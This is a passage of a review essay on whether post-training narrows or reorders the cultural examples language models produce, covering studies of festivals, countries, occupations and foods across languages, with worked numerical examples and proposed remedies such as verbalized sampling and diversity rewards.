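Moving one word shifted Japan's share by about 13 points and put Canada just ahead. This estimate ignores other countries and assumes that each name is a single token. If a researcher had given one wording to a base model and the other to its tuned version, the change in first place would have looked like displacement. Even if both models received the same wording, averaging over several wordings would be safer.

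The default also differs between models from the same company. GPT-4.1 answered Brazil in 190 of 200 cases, while GPT-5 mostly answered Japan and gave Brazil four times. Janowicz and colleagues argue that the frequency of each name in the training data does not readily explain this. English web pages almost certainly mention the United States more often than any of these three countries, yet it wasn't the default for any of the three models.

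That looks more like displacement than any of the evidence on festivals or foods does. Many people also feel warmly about Japan, Canada and Brazil, which would fit the hypothesis about inoffensive examples. But OpenAI hasn't released the base models, and nobody in this experiment rated how offensive each country would be as an answer. The base models might also avoid the United States, perhaps because quiz questions seldom have such an obvious answer.

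Models agree more closely on some other kinds of place. All 11 models in the category-production study described earlier consistently named the San Diego Zoo when asked for a zoo. Janowicz and colleagues propose measuring the strength of such a default by the lowest temperature at which other answers appear with a chosen frequency. This would be useful for measuring narrowing, but it would miss a change from one strong default to another.

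Images can be narrower still. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's image generators draw Vienna 30 times each. St. Stephen's Cathedral was the main landmark in 97% of GPT Image 1's pictures, which gave an effective number of 1.07 landmarks. DALL·E 2, the oldest generator, spread its pictures more evenly over landmarks, but a third of its pictures had no recognisable landmark. The newest, GPT Image 1.5, was among the most varied once Liu and colleagues allowed for how similar the landmarks were. These generators differ in far more than post-training, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

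Two other studies suggest that a general prompt shows only part of what a model can produce. *Operationalizing Geographic Diversity for the Evaluation of AI-Generated Content* (2025) found that changing the kind or scale of place in the prompt could make chatbots' answers more varied. In *AI's Blind Spots* (2025), researchers asked two image generators for pictures of the "USA" and got mostly big-city scenes. But when they named individual states and capitals, the generators could tell many of them apart.

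### Omission and simplification

A model's output can leave out a culture or reduce it to one theme. *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (Qadri, Davani and colleagues, 2025) calls these omission and simplification, and tests for each in models that Google released in 2022 and 2023. The models are now far out of date, but the results are useful here because one model had only been pretrained.

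One study of simplification used PaLM, a pretrained model, prompted to respond like a chatbot. The model wrote 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities, and raters marked the themes in each description. Eight of the ten cities whose descriptions had the most cultural content, such as art and museums, were in the West, while nine of the ten with the least were in Africa or Asia. The pattern was roughly reversed for economic content.

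One of PaLM's descriptions mentioned Riyadh's oppressive laws and religious police, and another was about the civil war in Mogadishu. Preference tuning might well discourage such sentences. If it replaced them with sentences about museums and markets, the descriptions would be more pleasant and perhaps more balanced, but they could still omit things that matter to the people who live there.

Qadri and colleagues studied omission by asking a service built on PaLM 2 for travel advice 280 times, with requests such as "I like art. Which city should I visit?" The service never recommended a city in western, eastern or central Africa, Central Asia or the Caribbean. London was its only recommendation in northern Europe, and Paris made up 94% of its recommendations in western Europe.

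These requests are for a good city to visit, not a typical one, so the answers should lean toward the ideal. The ideal still depended on the traveller's stated interest, since southern Asia appeared mainly in answers about spiritual journeys. A base model would have learned similar associations from guidebooks and travel articles. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so they can't show whether tuning made either problem worse.

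### When tuning adds examples

Developers also try to make models more inclusive, which could shift the models' examples in the opposite direction, toward ones that some users find less familiar or even objectionable.

In a well-known case, Google's Gemini generated pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers who were Black, Asian or female. Janowicz and colleagues describe this as a likely over-correction, but it may not have come from tuning. Some image systems, including OpenAI's, rewrite the user's request before generating an image, and an instruction to add variety at that stage would have the same effect.

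Generated stories show a more systematic skew toward women. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) tested ten language models on stories about people in 106 occupations. Women typically made up between 65% and just over 80% of the characters, compared with about 53% in American labour statistics. In 35 occupations, at least 80% of the stories had a female character, while only five occupations had a similar majority of men. Models often made lawyers and emergency medical workers women, though these jobs are evenly split or lean slightly male. *Neutrality Bites* cites a similar finding for ChatGPT and suggests that efforts to avoid bias may be responsible.

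In some jobs, the gender that is the minority in the workforce is the majority in the models' output. Whether tuning caused this depends on whether the base models' output already shows the same reversal. Much of the fiction on the web may already have a larger share of women than the workforce does, and a base model would learn this pattern.

An increase in one kind of variety can accompany a loss of another. Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, gave models 826 completed personality questionnaires and asked them to invent a person to match each one. The table compares two tuned models from OpenAI:

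| Share of invented people | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ+ | 0.1% | 29.9% |
| Non-binary | 0.1% | 29.2% |
| White | 88.6% | 99.0% |
| Agnostic | 91.1% | 84.7% |
| Politically conservative | 0.0% | 0.1% |

GPT-4o described many people whom GPT-3.5 almost never did, but its population was even whiter and included almost no conservatives. The two models have different base models, so these differences could come from pretraining.

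The increase may not reflect inclusiveness either. When Amidei and colleagues altered the questionnaires to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait associated with hostility and disregard for convention, the LGBTQ+ share of the people GPT-4o generated rose to 94%. They warn that this could reflect a stereotype of these identities as a sign of illness.

The near-absence of people who aren't white also depends on the prompt. When Janowicz and colleagues asked GPT-4o for realistic residents of Los Angeles, 27% of those it generated were non-Hispanic white, 35% Hispanic, 20% Black and 18% Asian. Naming a diverse city was apparently enough to make the model include groups that hardly appeared when the prompt contained only a questionnaire.

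The one direct comparison between models with and without preference tuning comes from video generators. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) found that tuning could reduce some ethnic imbalances and also reduce the overall diversity of the people shown. Both can happen at once, for example, if a base model shows three groups in the proportions 60, 20 and 20, and its tuned version shows them at 50, 50 and 0. The largest group has become less dominant, but one group has disappeared and the effective number of groups has fallen from 2.27 to 2.

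## How the favoured examples vary with language

Speakers of different languages name different examples, so a model that answers "Name a festival" with Christmas in English and Diwali in Hindi may be matching what speakers of each language would say. Researchers need to know how much speakers' answers differ before they can tell whether post-training makes a model favour English speakers' examples in other languages.

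### Speakers of five languages

Gupta and colleagues compared published naming norms from the United States, France, Portugal, Germany and Spain in the eight categories that all five sets cover. For each pair of languages, they correlated the two rankings of examples within each category and averaged the eight results. The averages ranged from 0.25 to 0.71. The average was highest for English and French, followed by English and Spanish at 0.63. It was only 0.48 for Spanish and Portuguese, although Spain and Portugal are neighbours.

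Agreement between languages depended heavily on the category. The table gives the median correlation for people, then for GPT-4o-mini, which rated exemplars in each language.

| Category | Exemplars in all five norms | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 7 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Vehicles | 6 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Animals | 15 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Clothes | 6 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Fruits | 12 | 0.42 | 0.89 |
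| Musical instruments | 10 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| Vegetables | 10 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Professions | 11 | −0.11 | 0.38 |

Some of the differences between countries may come from how researchers collected the norms. The American and French participants were adults who had 30 seconds per category, while the German norms come from 20 people with no time limit. The Portuguese participants were children, some only three years old, so the low figures for Portuguese may reflect age more than nationality.

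The comparison also covers few exemplars. The median category had 49 exemplars in a single language but only 10 shared by all five languages. With six exemplars, the correlation between two unrelated rankings typically differs from zero by about 0.45, so the figures for clothes and vehicles are very rough.

Leaving out exemplars that aren't in all five norms also removes local favourites. If most Germans listed a vegetable that no American did, it would drop out of the comparison. The correlations therefore cover only shared exemplars, and the full differences between countries are probably larger. Some of the agreement may also be false, since "football" is a typical sport on both sides of the Atlantic but refers to different games.

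### One tuned model in five languages

GPT-4o-mini's ratings matched the rankings of French speakers best, with a correlation of 0.74. It was 0.69 for English, 0.46 for German, 0.44 for Spanish and 0.17 for Portuguese. The amount of training text doesn't explain this order. By an outside estimate for the related GPT-4o, English makes up 28% of the text and French 2.9%, about the same as Spanish.

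The model's ratings were mostly more alike across languages than people's rankings, except when one of the languages was Portuguese. When the model was prompted in German or Spanish, its match with the American norms was above 0.58, which is higher than its match with German or Spanish speakers. This gap may not reflect an English default, because Gupta and colleagues used every exemplar when comparing the model with speakers of the same language, but only the shared ones when comparing across languages. Shared exemplars are likely to be well known everywhere, which could make them easier to rank.

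Even a clear English default in GPT-4o-mini would not show what tuning changed. Suppose the model's ratings in two languages correlate at 0.7. Tuning made the ratings more alike across the two languages if the base model's correlation was 0.5, and less alike if it was 0.9. OpenAI has not released the base model, so nobody outside the company can make this comparison.

Pedrotti and colleagues' Italian study of 187 everyday categories has the same limitation. Mistral's NeMo model came closest to people's answers, reproducing on average 24% of the five exemplars they named most readily. Across all eight models, the overlap was 29% for foods and animals but only 12% for body parts and furnishings.

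The dogs Italians named most readily were the labrador, German shepherd, dachshund, chihuahua and golden retriever. Five of the eight models put the bulldog in their top five, although chihuahuas and dalmatians appear more often than bulldogs in Italian web text. English text might have made the bulldog prominent, but the study didn't test this.

The paper's footnote for NeMo links to a base model, while those for the Llama models link to tuned versions. If Pedrotti and colleagues did run the base version, the model that best matched people had no post-training. That would be only weak evidence that post-training worsens the match, because NeMo's developers also designed it to be strong in Italian.

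### How English tuning could change answers in Hindi

Developers have often tuned models mostly in English. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) found that English made up 87% of the SFT examples for one open model, Tülu 2, and 99.9% of those for another, Zephyr.

The formula for preference tuning shows what could happen if a preference learned from English comparisons also applies in Hindi. Let τ be the share of the preference that carries over, from 0 to 1. If English-speaking raters prefer familiar answers, the tuned probability of a festival in Hindi is

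t(y) ∝ p_Hindi(y) × p_English(y)^(τα/β)

where α is the strength of the typicality bias and β the size of the KL penalty, as before. The English probability appears because the raters prefer what is familiar to them. In this invented example, α/β is 1:

| | English, base | English, tuned | Hindi, base | Hindi, half carries over | Hindi, all carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christmas | 70% | 91% | 20% | 34% | 52% |
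| Diwali | 20% | 7% | 50% | 46% | 37% |
| Holi | 10% | 2% | 30% | 20% | 11% |

In English, tuning narrows the answers without changing their order. In Hindi, the same preference moves Christmas from last place to first if it carries over fully, and Christmas overtakes Diwali once τ exceeds about 0.73. A typicality bias can therefore reorder festivals in another language even when it cannot do so in the raters' own.

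The best evidence that training on English preferences can affect other languages concerns abusive language. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) used DPO to train several multilingual models on 24,576 English pairs, each with one toxic continuation and one harmless one. They gave the models provocative texts in 17 languages and collected 25 continuations of each. Before DPO, mGPT, a small multilingual base model, produced at least one toxic continuation for 46.8% of the texts, compared with 3.9% afterwards. For Llama 3 8B, the figure fell from 64.2% to 20.1%.

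Li, Yong and Bach traced the effect to internal units that respond to toxic text in several languages. DPO had made these units less active. Transfer was stronger for languages whose sentences the model could match with their English translations. In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech, so τ probably differs between languages. In most of the larger models, the wording of the continuations also became less varied.

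However, insults are very different from festival names, and a single automatic tool judged toxicity in every language. Other preferences may carry over less well. Earlier studies found that training a model in English to refuse malicious requests did little to improve its refusals in some other languages. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned on English ratings of word familiarity, whose ratings in Spanish, German and Dutch got gradually worse.

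Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave four tuned models a moral questionnaire in eight languages. Their answers varied considerably between languages, although some models adapted better than others. The study didn't test the base models, so we can't tell whether tuning had reduced that variation.

### How often post-training touches on culture

A preference about festivals can carry over only if the model learns it first. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label 5.6 million pieces of text, mostly training data, by whether they had cultural content, including foods and holidays.

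| Data | Stage | Share with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 65% |
| Dolci Instruct | SFT | 12% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference tuning | 18% |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning | 0.8% |

Mathematics and code explain part of the drop, but the share also falls within general subjects, from 74% in pretraining to 28% in SFT. The measurement may exaggerate the difference, because the model read whole web documents but only the user's side of the post-training examples. A long web page is much more likely to mention a holiday than a one-line request.

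Adding languages to a dataset increased the number of places it covered, but beyond a point didn't increase the share of examples with cultural content. How developers collected the data mattered more. In the Aya Dataset, which a large community of volunteers wrote in many languages, 68% of the examples had cultural content.

Ryan and colleagues found that a reward model's preferences may have little effect on subjects that rarely come up in training. They gave the reward model for Starling, a 2023 chatbot, 554 questions from Reddit such as "Which country has the best flag?", with each of 181 countries as the answer. Its average ranking of the countries had a correlation of 0.93 with Americans' opinions in a 2017 Gallup poll. Yet Starling itself ranked the countries much like its base model, Mistral 7B, and not like the reward model. The same could be true of festivals, in which case the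 reward model would do little to change which festivals a chatbot favours in any language.

### Comparisons before and after tuning

The first reports of English favourites in other languages were about models that had already been tuned. In *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) asked three OpenAI models for lists of ten public holidays, songs, mountains and other things in 11 languages. ChatGPT included Thanksgiving in its Chinese and Arabic lists of holidays. In languages other than English, an average of 3.1 of text-davinci-003's ten answers suited the language's culture, compared with 1.4 for ChatGPT and 1.2 for GPT-4.

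Wang and colleagues suggest that the later models had more safety training, most of it in English. But their study included no base models for comparison, and the pretraining data may have changed too. Baidu's ERNIE, trained on Chinese and English, gave 7.6 suitable answers in Chinese, compared with 1.8 for GPT-4. ERNIE's training text and tuning both differ from GPT-4's, so either could explain the gap.

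Ryan and colleagues compared models before and after tuning, using the older models Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. They took 245 questions from international opinion surveys and measured how closely each model's probabilities matched the answers in seven countries. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, the base version of Llama 2 was 2.5 points closer to Nigerian than to American opinion, while the tuned version was 3.5 points closer to American opinion. Tuning also increased how much closer the model was to American than to Jordanian opinion, from 0.3 to 4.5 points, and than to Chinese opinion, from 1.4 to 3.1. The differences between the American match and those for Germany and Australia hardly changed.

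All the tuned models shifted from Nigerian toward American opinion in this way, but narrowing the distribution of answers could produce such a shift by itself. Suppose 80% of Americans and 55% of Nigerians choose the first of two answers, and a base model gives it a probability of 60%, which is closer to the Nigerian figure. If tuning squares the probabilities and rescales them, the first answer rises to 69%, which is closer to the American figure, though the order of the two answers is the same.

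A more recent experiment avoids this problem. In *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025) tuned copies of a pretrained 12-billion-parameter Gemma model in several ways. They trained one copy on 6,000 English requests and responses, machine-translated into six other languages. They trained another on preference pairs built from the same data, in which the better response was the one in the language of the question. They then tested general knowledge and everyday local knowledge in the six languages. The local questions didn't name a country, so the model had to infer it from the language.

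After preference tuning, the general knowledge score rose by 1.9 points but the local knowledge score fell by 3.4. SFT on the translated data also lowered the local knowledge score, but by less. The score counts only which option ranks first, so tuning must have moved some correct local answers out of first place. The model had not simply become worse at the languages, because its general knowledge score improved.

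This is the clearest evidence of displacement in other languages, but the drop is small and the training was unusual. The preference pairs rewarded answering in the right language rather than giving answers raters liked, and the methods were meant to make the model's languages more alike. Tuning on data from local writers might give a different result.

Tuning doesn't weaken every connection between an example and its community. In *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, Floro and Benedetto (2026) asked four pairs of base and tuned models questions such as whether a festival should choose a Chinese or a white American presenter, equally experienced, to speak on feng shui. The models could also answer that either would do. Floro and Benedetto measured how much the log odds of that answer changed when the people in the question included someone from the relevant culture. The change was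 0.04 to 0.19 in the base models and 0.91 to 3.45 in the tuned ones. The tuned models clearly still had the connection, but this doesn't prove that tuning strengthened it, because base models may just be bad at multiple-choice questions.

### Translation, personas and the choice of norms

A translated category name may not cover the same things as the original. In German, "Festival" usually means a music or film festival, while "Fest" also covers Christmas and Oktoberfest. If a researcher translated "Name a festival" using "Festival", the German answers would contain more rock concerts than the English ones because of the translation, not tuning. Gupta and colleagues had GPT-4o translate their prompts, so a tuned model's word choices could have affected their results. Native speakers should check translated prompts for such differences in meaning.

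To compare answers across languages, *MAKIEval* (2025) matches them using Wikidata, a public database that gives each thing the same code in every language, so "Weihnachten" and "Christmas" count as the same answer. Across 13 languages, it found that models' answers overlapped most between European languages.

Gupta and colleagues changed the country of the model's persona whenever they changed the language, so their results can't separate the two effects. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* varied language and country independently. When asked in Japanese what colour pumpkins are, GPT-4o answered orange, but when asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered green. Across several models and languages, scores on questions about local culture were usually more than 10 points higher when the prompt was in English and named the country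 than when it was in the local language and didn't, and one model's gap in Bengali was 68 points.

Naming the country also made the models' stories more alike and more stereotyped, so a persona can cause some of the narrowing a researcher is looking for. The persona's effect varies between models and countries. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) found that most of eight tuned models were closest to the United States on a survey of cultural values when the prompt named no country. Naming a country moved seven of the eight closer to that country, but the models had trouble with Japan and China. A base model may respond less to such instructions than its tuned version does, so a fair comparison should include a run without a persona.

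Differences in fluency can also look like differences in cultural knowledge. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) separates the two by asking both local and culturally neutral questions in English and the local language. Suppose a model answers 65% of questions about Korea correctly in English and 60% in Korean, while its score on neutral questions falls from 85% to 70%. Its score drops 15 points on neutral questions but only 5 on local ones, so Korean has a 10-point advantage in local knowledge. Across 13 places and about 80 models, the local language nearly always had such an advantage. To study tuning, a researcher could calculate this advantage for the base model and the tuned one.

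The norms also have to come from people who represent the language's speakers. Most Portuguese speakers live in Brazil, so norms from children in Portugal are a poor standard for them. Christmas is a public holiday in Lebanon, so it isn't necessarily a foreign answer in Arabic. English speakers aren't a single community either. In a word-guessing game that Ryan and colleagues used, Mistral 7B's base model had similarly low accuracy with American, Nigerian and Indian players. SFT raised its accuracy by 29 points for the Americans, 20 for the Nigerians and 15 for the Indians.

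### Rating offence in each community

Category norms show which examples people name, but not which ones offend people, and a language model is a poor substitute for local raters. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares models' judgements of behaviour such as swearing and kissing with people's judgements in many societies. The models underestimated how much societies differ. Prompts in the local language removed between 22% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 69% (Claude Opus 4.6) of this shortfall. A researcher who relied on such a model would tend to get similar offence ratings for every country.

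Tuning may make a model worse at judging what offends people. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) tested Llama 3.2 1B on PRISM, a set of comparisons of model responses by people from many countries. The chosen and rejected responses were closer together in the preference-tuned model's internal representations than in the pretrained model's. This was one small model, but the result is another reason not to leave that judgment to a tuned model.

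People from outside the community can't replace local raters either. In *Whose Norms?*, people in five countries judged whether someone should follow a local custom or their own preference. Participants agreed with one another least when judging situations in their own culture. Outsiders may agree more because they know only the general rule, while local people know when it is acceptable to break it. High agreement between raters therefore doesn't guarantee that they are right about what offends.

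*Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that combining all raters into one score can erase well-supported minority views, using Malaysian judgements of what is acceptable. Suppose 60% of a country's raters object to pork and 7% object to beef. A majority rule would count only pork as offensive, even if the 7% included nearly every Hindu in the sample. Researchers should keep the ratings for each group as well as the total.

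Ratings from more than one community could show whose sense of offence a tuned model has picked up. Horse meat is an ordinary food in Kazakhstan, but many Americans would object to eating it. The earlier regression could include both communities' ratings when the model answers in Kazakh:

log(tuned share) = a + b × log(base share) + c₁ × Kazakh offence + c₂ × American offence + d × familiarity

If c₁ is negative and c₂ is near zero, the model avoids examples that offend Kazakh speakers. If c₂ is negative instead, the model has come to favour horse meat less because Americans object to it, even though the people asking the question may eat it themselves.

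## Whether the missing examples can be recovered

A Kazakh speaker who never gets horse meat when asking a model for examples of food might still get it by wording the request differently. This can work if tuning left the model's association between horse meat and food intact and only put other foods ahead of it. If tuning erased the association, only more training can restore it.

The two possibilities predict different results for other kinds of request:

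| Request to the tuned model | If tuning erased the example | If tuning only moved it down |
|---|---|---|
| List all the foods you can think of | Missing, although the base model lists it | Present, probably late in the list |
| List foods with the probability of each | Missing, or given an arbitrary share | Present, with a plausible share |
| Rate how typical horse meat is as a food | Rating far from the base model's | Rating close to the base model's |

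Asking for a rating is the weakest test because the question names the example. A model that no longer associated horse meat with dinner could still infer from the word "meat" that people eat it.

### Asking for answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues, who attribute narrowing to raters' preference for the familiar, also propose a workaround. In their method, verbalized sampling, a user asks the model for several answers at once, with a probability for each. A program can then pick one at random, weighted by those probabilities.

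One argument is that a tuned model gives the most typical response to whatever request it receives. The most typical response to "Name a festival" may be Christmas, but the most typical list of five festivals would include others. When the request also asks for probabilities, the most typical response should be a table of answers with probabilities that resemble their frequencies in the pretraining text. The model writes these probabilities as text, so they can differ greatly from how often it would give each answer.

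The test closest to category naming asked models to name a US state. Zhang and colleagues counted how often each state's name occurs in RedPajama, an open collection of about 900 million web documents. They compared those frequencies with the output of two tuned models under three kinds of request. The table gives the KL divergence of the models' output from the web frequencies, where 0 means identical shares.

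| Request | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| One state at a time, 500 times | 14.89 | 16.16 |
| A list of all the states | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| A list with probabilities | 0.13 | 0.12 |

When asked for one state at a time, the models kept returning a few, such as California and Texas. The figures in the first row exaggerate the difference, though. The divergence can be near 15 here only if a tiny number replaces the zero share of each state the model never named, and the result depends on the number chosen. The plain list, which names every state once and so gives each a 2% share, is a fairer comparison. The stated probabilities remove about 70% of the list's divergence.

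Both models therefore still had information about all 50 states and roughly how often people mention them. This is evidence against erasure, but it doesn't show that the base models' preferences survived tuning. Neither developer has released its base model, and RedPajama is only a substitute for their training text. A model could also estimate similar shares from the states' populations, because people write more about populous states. Zhang and colleagues call the test a proof of concept. It also can't show whether offensive examples come back, because few people find the name of a state offensive.

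A broader test used 40 questions of the same kind, each with at least 20 correct answers. Eight models gave 100 answers per question with each method. Separate requests for one answer covered 10% of the correct answers on average, while plain lists covered 64% and lists with probabilities 67%. Asking for further answers and probabilities in the same conversation raised coverage to 71%. Much of the gain is automatic, because lists don't normally repeat answers. In a category with 50 members, a model that listed the same 20 every time would cover 40%, and one that always gave the same single answer would cover 2%.

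The most prominent claim about recovery comes from a study of poems by Zhang and colleagues, who measured how much a model's poems differed from one another in meaning, on a scale from 0% to 100%. The base model behind Tülu 3 70B scored 45.4%. With ordinary requests, the score was 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. Verbalized sampling raised the score after DPO to about 30%, which is 66.8% of the base model's score. But the score measures only variety, so even a full recovery would not show that the model was writing about the same subjects as the base model.

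### Simply asking for everything

Asking for probabilities may be unnecessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request to list every possible answer. One test used 23 questions with a fixed set of answers, such as the countries of North America. Liu, Xu and colleagues also tried putting the instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, as Zhang and colleagues had done. The table gives the share of correct answers covered after 50 answers.

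| Instruction | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 88.6% | 89.8% |
| List with probabilities | 89.8% | 84.3% |
| Plain list, in the system prompt | 72.0% | 68.1% |
| List with probabilities, in the system prompt | 79.2% | 68.6% |

The position of the instruction mattered more than the probabilities. On open-ended requests, such as asking for a joke, the plain list did slightly better than verbalized sampling for both models. Someone who only wants to see the missing examples can therefore ask for a full list. The probabilities are useful to someone who also wants to know how common each example is.

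With enough answers, nearly all the models that Liu, Xu and colleagues tested covered more than 90% of the fixed sets. This makes erasure unlikely for small, well-known categories. But web pages often list the days of the week or the countries of a continent in full, and nobody has a complete list of festivals. A model could more easily lose a local festival that appears on few pages.

Long lists also contain worse answers. On requests from real users, 50 answers given one at a time included an average of 13.7 distinct ones, with a mean quality of 4.9 out of 10. Fifty answers from lists included 27.8 distinct ones, but their mean quality was 3.7, and later answers in a list scored lower than earlier ones. These scores came from a reward model. If it favors familiar answers, as some reward models do, it would score rare examples lower even when they were good.

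None of these tests compares a tuned model with its own base model on the same lists. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) compares base and tuned pairs from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families on stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another model labelled each story's location, genre, cultural context and five other features. When asked for several different stories in one conversation, the tuned models varied these features more, but still less than the base models did. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, whereas larger tuned models mostly wrote less varied ones. Results from small models may therefore understate how much variety prompting fails to recover in large ones.

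### Temperature and personas

In theory, if tuning raises the probability of every one-token answer to the power γ, sampling at a higher temperature, equal to γ, undoes the narrowing exactly. In the earlier drinks example, γ was 2, so a temperature of 2 restores the base model's shares.

Raising the sampling temperature can't return a displaced example to first place, because it narrows the gaps between examples' shares without changing their order. When raters also disliked alcohol, juice rose to first place with 40%, ahead of beer with 32%. At a temperature of 2, juice still leads, with 33% to beer's 29%.

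Even narrowing is hard to undo this way in practice, because raising the temperature also makes nonsense more likely. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues studied this problem in 14 models in *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026). In one of their examples of narrow output, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city. In the distributions they examined, a few valid continuations had most of the probability, and the rest was spread over a long tail of rare valid continuations mixed with invalid ones.

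An invented example shows why such a tail matters. Suppose a model gives Christmas 90% of the probability and nine other festivals 1% each, and that 10,000 useless tokens share the last 1%:

| Temperature | Christmas | Nine other festivals | Useless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 18% | 43% |
| 2 | 8% | 8% | 84% |

The other festivals gain at first, but then the useless answers take over because there are so many of them. Programs often cut off the least likely tokens to prevent this. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that no cutoff worked well, since valid tokens often ranked below invalid ones. They also proved that, under certain conditions, the losses multiply with each token, so the problem should be smaller for names than for stories. A researcher counting festivals can discard the useless answers, which a chatbot user would have to read.

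There is less evidence on personas, and it isn't encouraging. Murthy and colleagues' simulated people didn't vary the way real people do, and naming a country made models' stories more stereotyped. A persona may therefore just replace one narrow set of examples with another.

### When instructions stop working

All of these workarounds except temperature rely on the model responding to instructions in the prompt. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) show that training can weaken this ability, which they call steerability. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one value, with a separate run for each value in six such pairs.

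With SFT, the models soon chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions when the prompt didn't specify a view. As training continued, they also became worse at answering from the opposite side when told to. The same happened with RLHF and DPO, and a weaker KL penalty made the effect stronger. Similarly, a model trained always to answer "Christmas" when asked for a festival might eventually give that answer even to someone who asked for a Hindu festival.

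Dierking and colleagues then checked whether the models could still tell which answer matched the view in the prompt, and mostly they couldn't. When a model failed to follow an instruction, it usually failed this recognition test too, so in few of these failures did the model recognize the right answer but not give it.

Dierking and colleagues took the final Llama versions, whose steerability was close to zero, and trained them briefly on recognition questions alone. Recognition and steerability both rose above 90% on new questions, while the models mostly kept their trained default. This quick recovery suggests that much of the underlying knowledge had not been erased, although the recognition questions were similar enough to the steering prompts to explain part of the recovery. Some models could also still write arguments for the opposite view after they had stopped choosing it in multiple-choice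 questions.

The training was deliberately one-sided, so the results don't describe ordinary chatbots. GPT-4.1 mini had already been through OpenAI's post-training, and it followed instructions from either side well before the experiment began, so commercial post-training evidently doesn't always destroy steerability. The risk of losing it is probably greatest for subjects where the training examples nearly always favour the same answer.

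### Changes inside the model

Researchers can also look for erasure in a model's internal representations instead of its answers. In *MENTIS*, Saha, Raina and colleagues (2026) compared instruction-tuned models with their preference-tuned versions in four families with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their main measure, torsion, is how much a text's representation rotates from one layer to the next. They calculated how much preference tuning changed the torsion for 18 concepts.

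The average shift was 1.74 for normative concepts, such as justice, and 1.47 for factual ones. This fits the idea that preference tuning affects value-laden subjects more than neutral ones. But the benchmark labels "war", the concept that shifted most, as factual. Moving it to the normative group would widen the gap, but relabeling it after seeing the result would make the argument circular.

In all four families, the shift was also larger for safe prompts than for unsafe ones. Preference tuning therefore does more than teach models to refuse dangerous requests, and it could affect harmless requests such as "Name a festival".

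Torsion can't show whether a model has become more or less likely to name something, or whether it has lost knowledge, because a concept's representation could rotate differently while the model's answers stayed the same. Saha and colleagues stress that their results are correlational and that the raw changes are small, between 0.002 and 0.008 against a baseline of about 0.98. (The averages of 1.74 and 1.47 must be on a different scale.) They also relied mainly on one English benchmark and started from instruction-tuned models, so any change SFT caused was already present in both versions.

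The measure could still help with the question about offensive examples. A researcher could take festivals that are equally familiar but differ in how offensive raters consider them, compare their shifts, and check whether the festivals with larger shifts also lost more of their share of the answers.

### Remedies in training

Developers could also prevent the loss during training. A simple approach is to add a reward for variety to the preference-tuning objective. If the reward is λ times the entropy, the ideal result changes from t(y) to

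t(y)^(β/(β+λ)), rescaled to add up to 1

This is the same as sampling at a temperature of 1 + λ/β. It makes the shares more even without changing their order, so it can undo narrowing but not displacement.

Springer and colleagues try to preserve the base model's own range of subjects. During pretraining, they put a short annotation before each document, listing features such as its topic and the people in it. The model learns to write an annotation first and then a text that fits it. During SFT, the examples also contain annotations, but the model is not trained to predict them, only the response that follows. In symbols, if z is the annotation, the aim is

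P(response | request) = Σ R(z | request) × Q(response | request, z)

where R comes from pretraining and Q from SFT. Ideally, the model keeps choosing subjects as it did before SFT but writes about them as an assistant would.

This method reduced the loss of variety by up to a factor of six compared with ordinary SFT. For stories, a model with 2.5 billion parameters closed about 85% of the gap to the base model. The method could prevent displacement as well as narrowing, because R contains both the order and the variety of the subjects. For festivals, though, the annotation would have to include the name, because if it contained only the word "festival", SFT could still determine which one the model chose. Changes to the model's responses may also affect the annotations, since both depend on the same parameters. The experiments covered only SFT, so preference tuning could still reorder the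 subjects afterwards.

Dierking and colleagues propose giving the developer direct control over the shares. The developer sets a target for how often each perspective should appear, and training penalises departures from it. If each answer expresses one perspective, the ideal share is

new share ∝ (tuned share)^(1−α) × (target share)^α

where α runs from 0 to 1 and increases with the penalty. The next table applies this to the drinks example, treating each drink as a perspective and using the base model's shares as the target.

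| | Tuned | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer | 32% | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Wine | 18% | 24% | 27% | 30% |
| Juice | 40% | 29% | 24% | 20% |
| Tea | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Beer returns to first place once α passes 0.24, but wine doesn't overtake juice until α reaches 0.66. A weak penalty can therefore correct the top answer while leaving some lower-ranked answers out of place.

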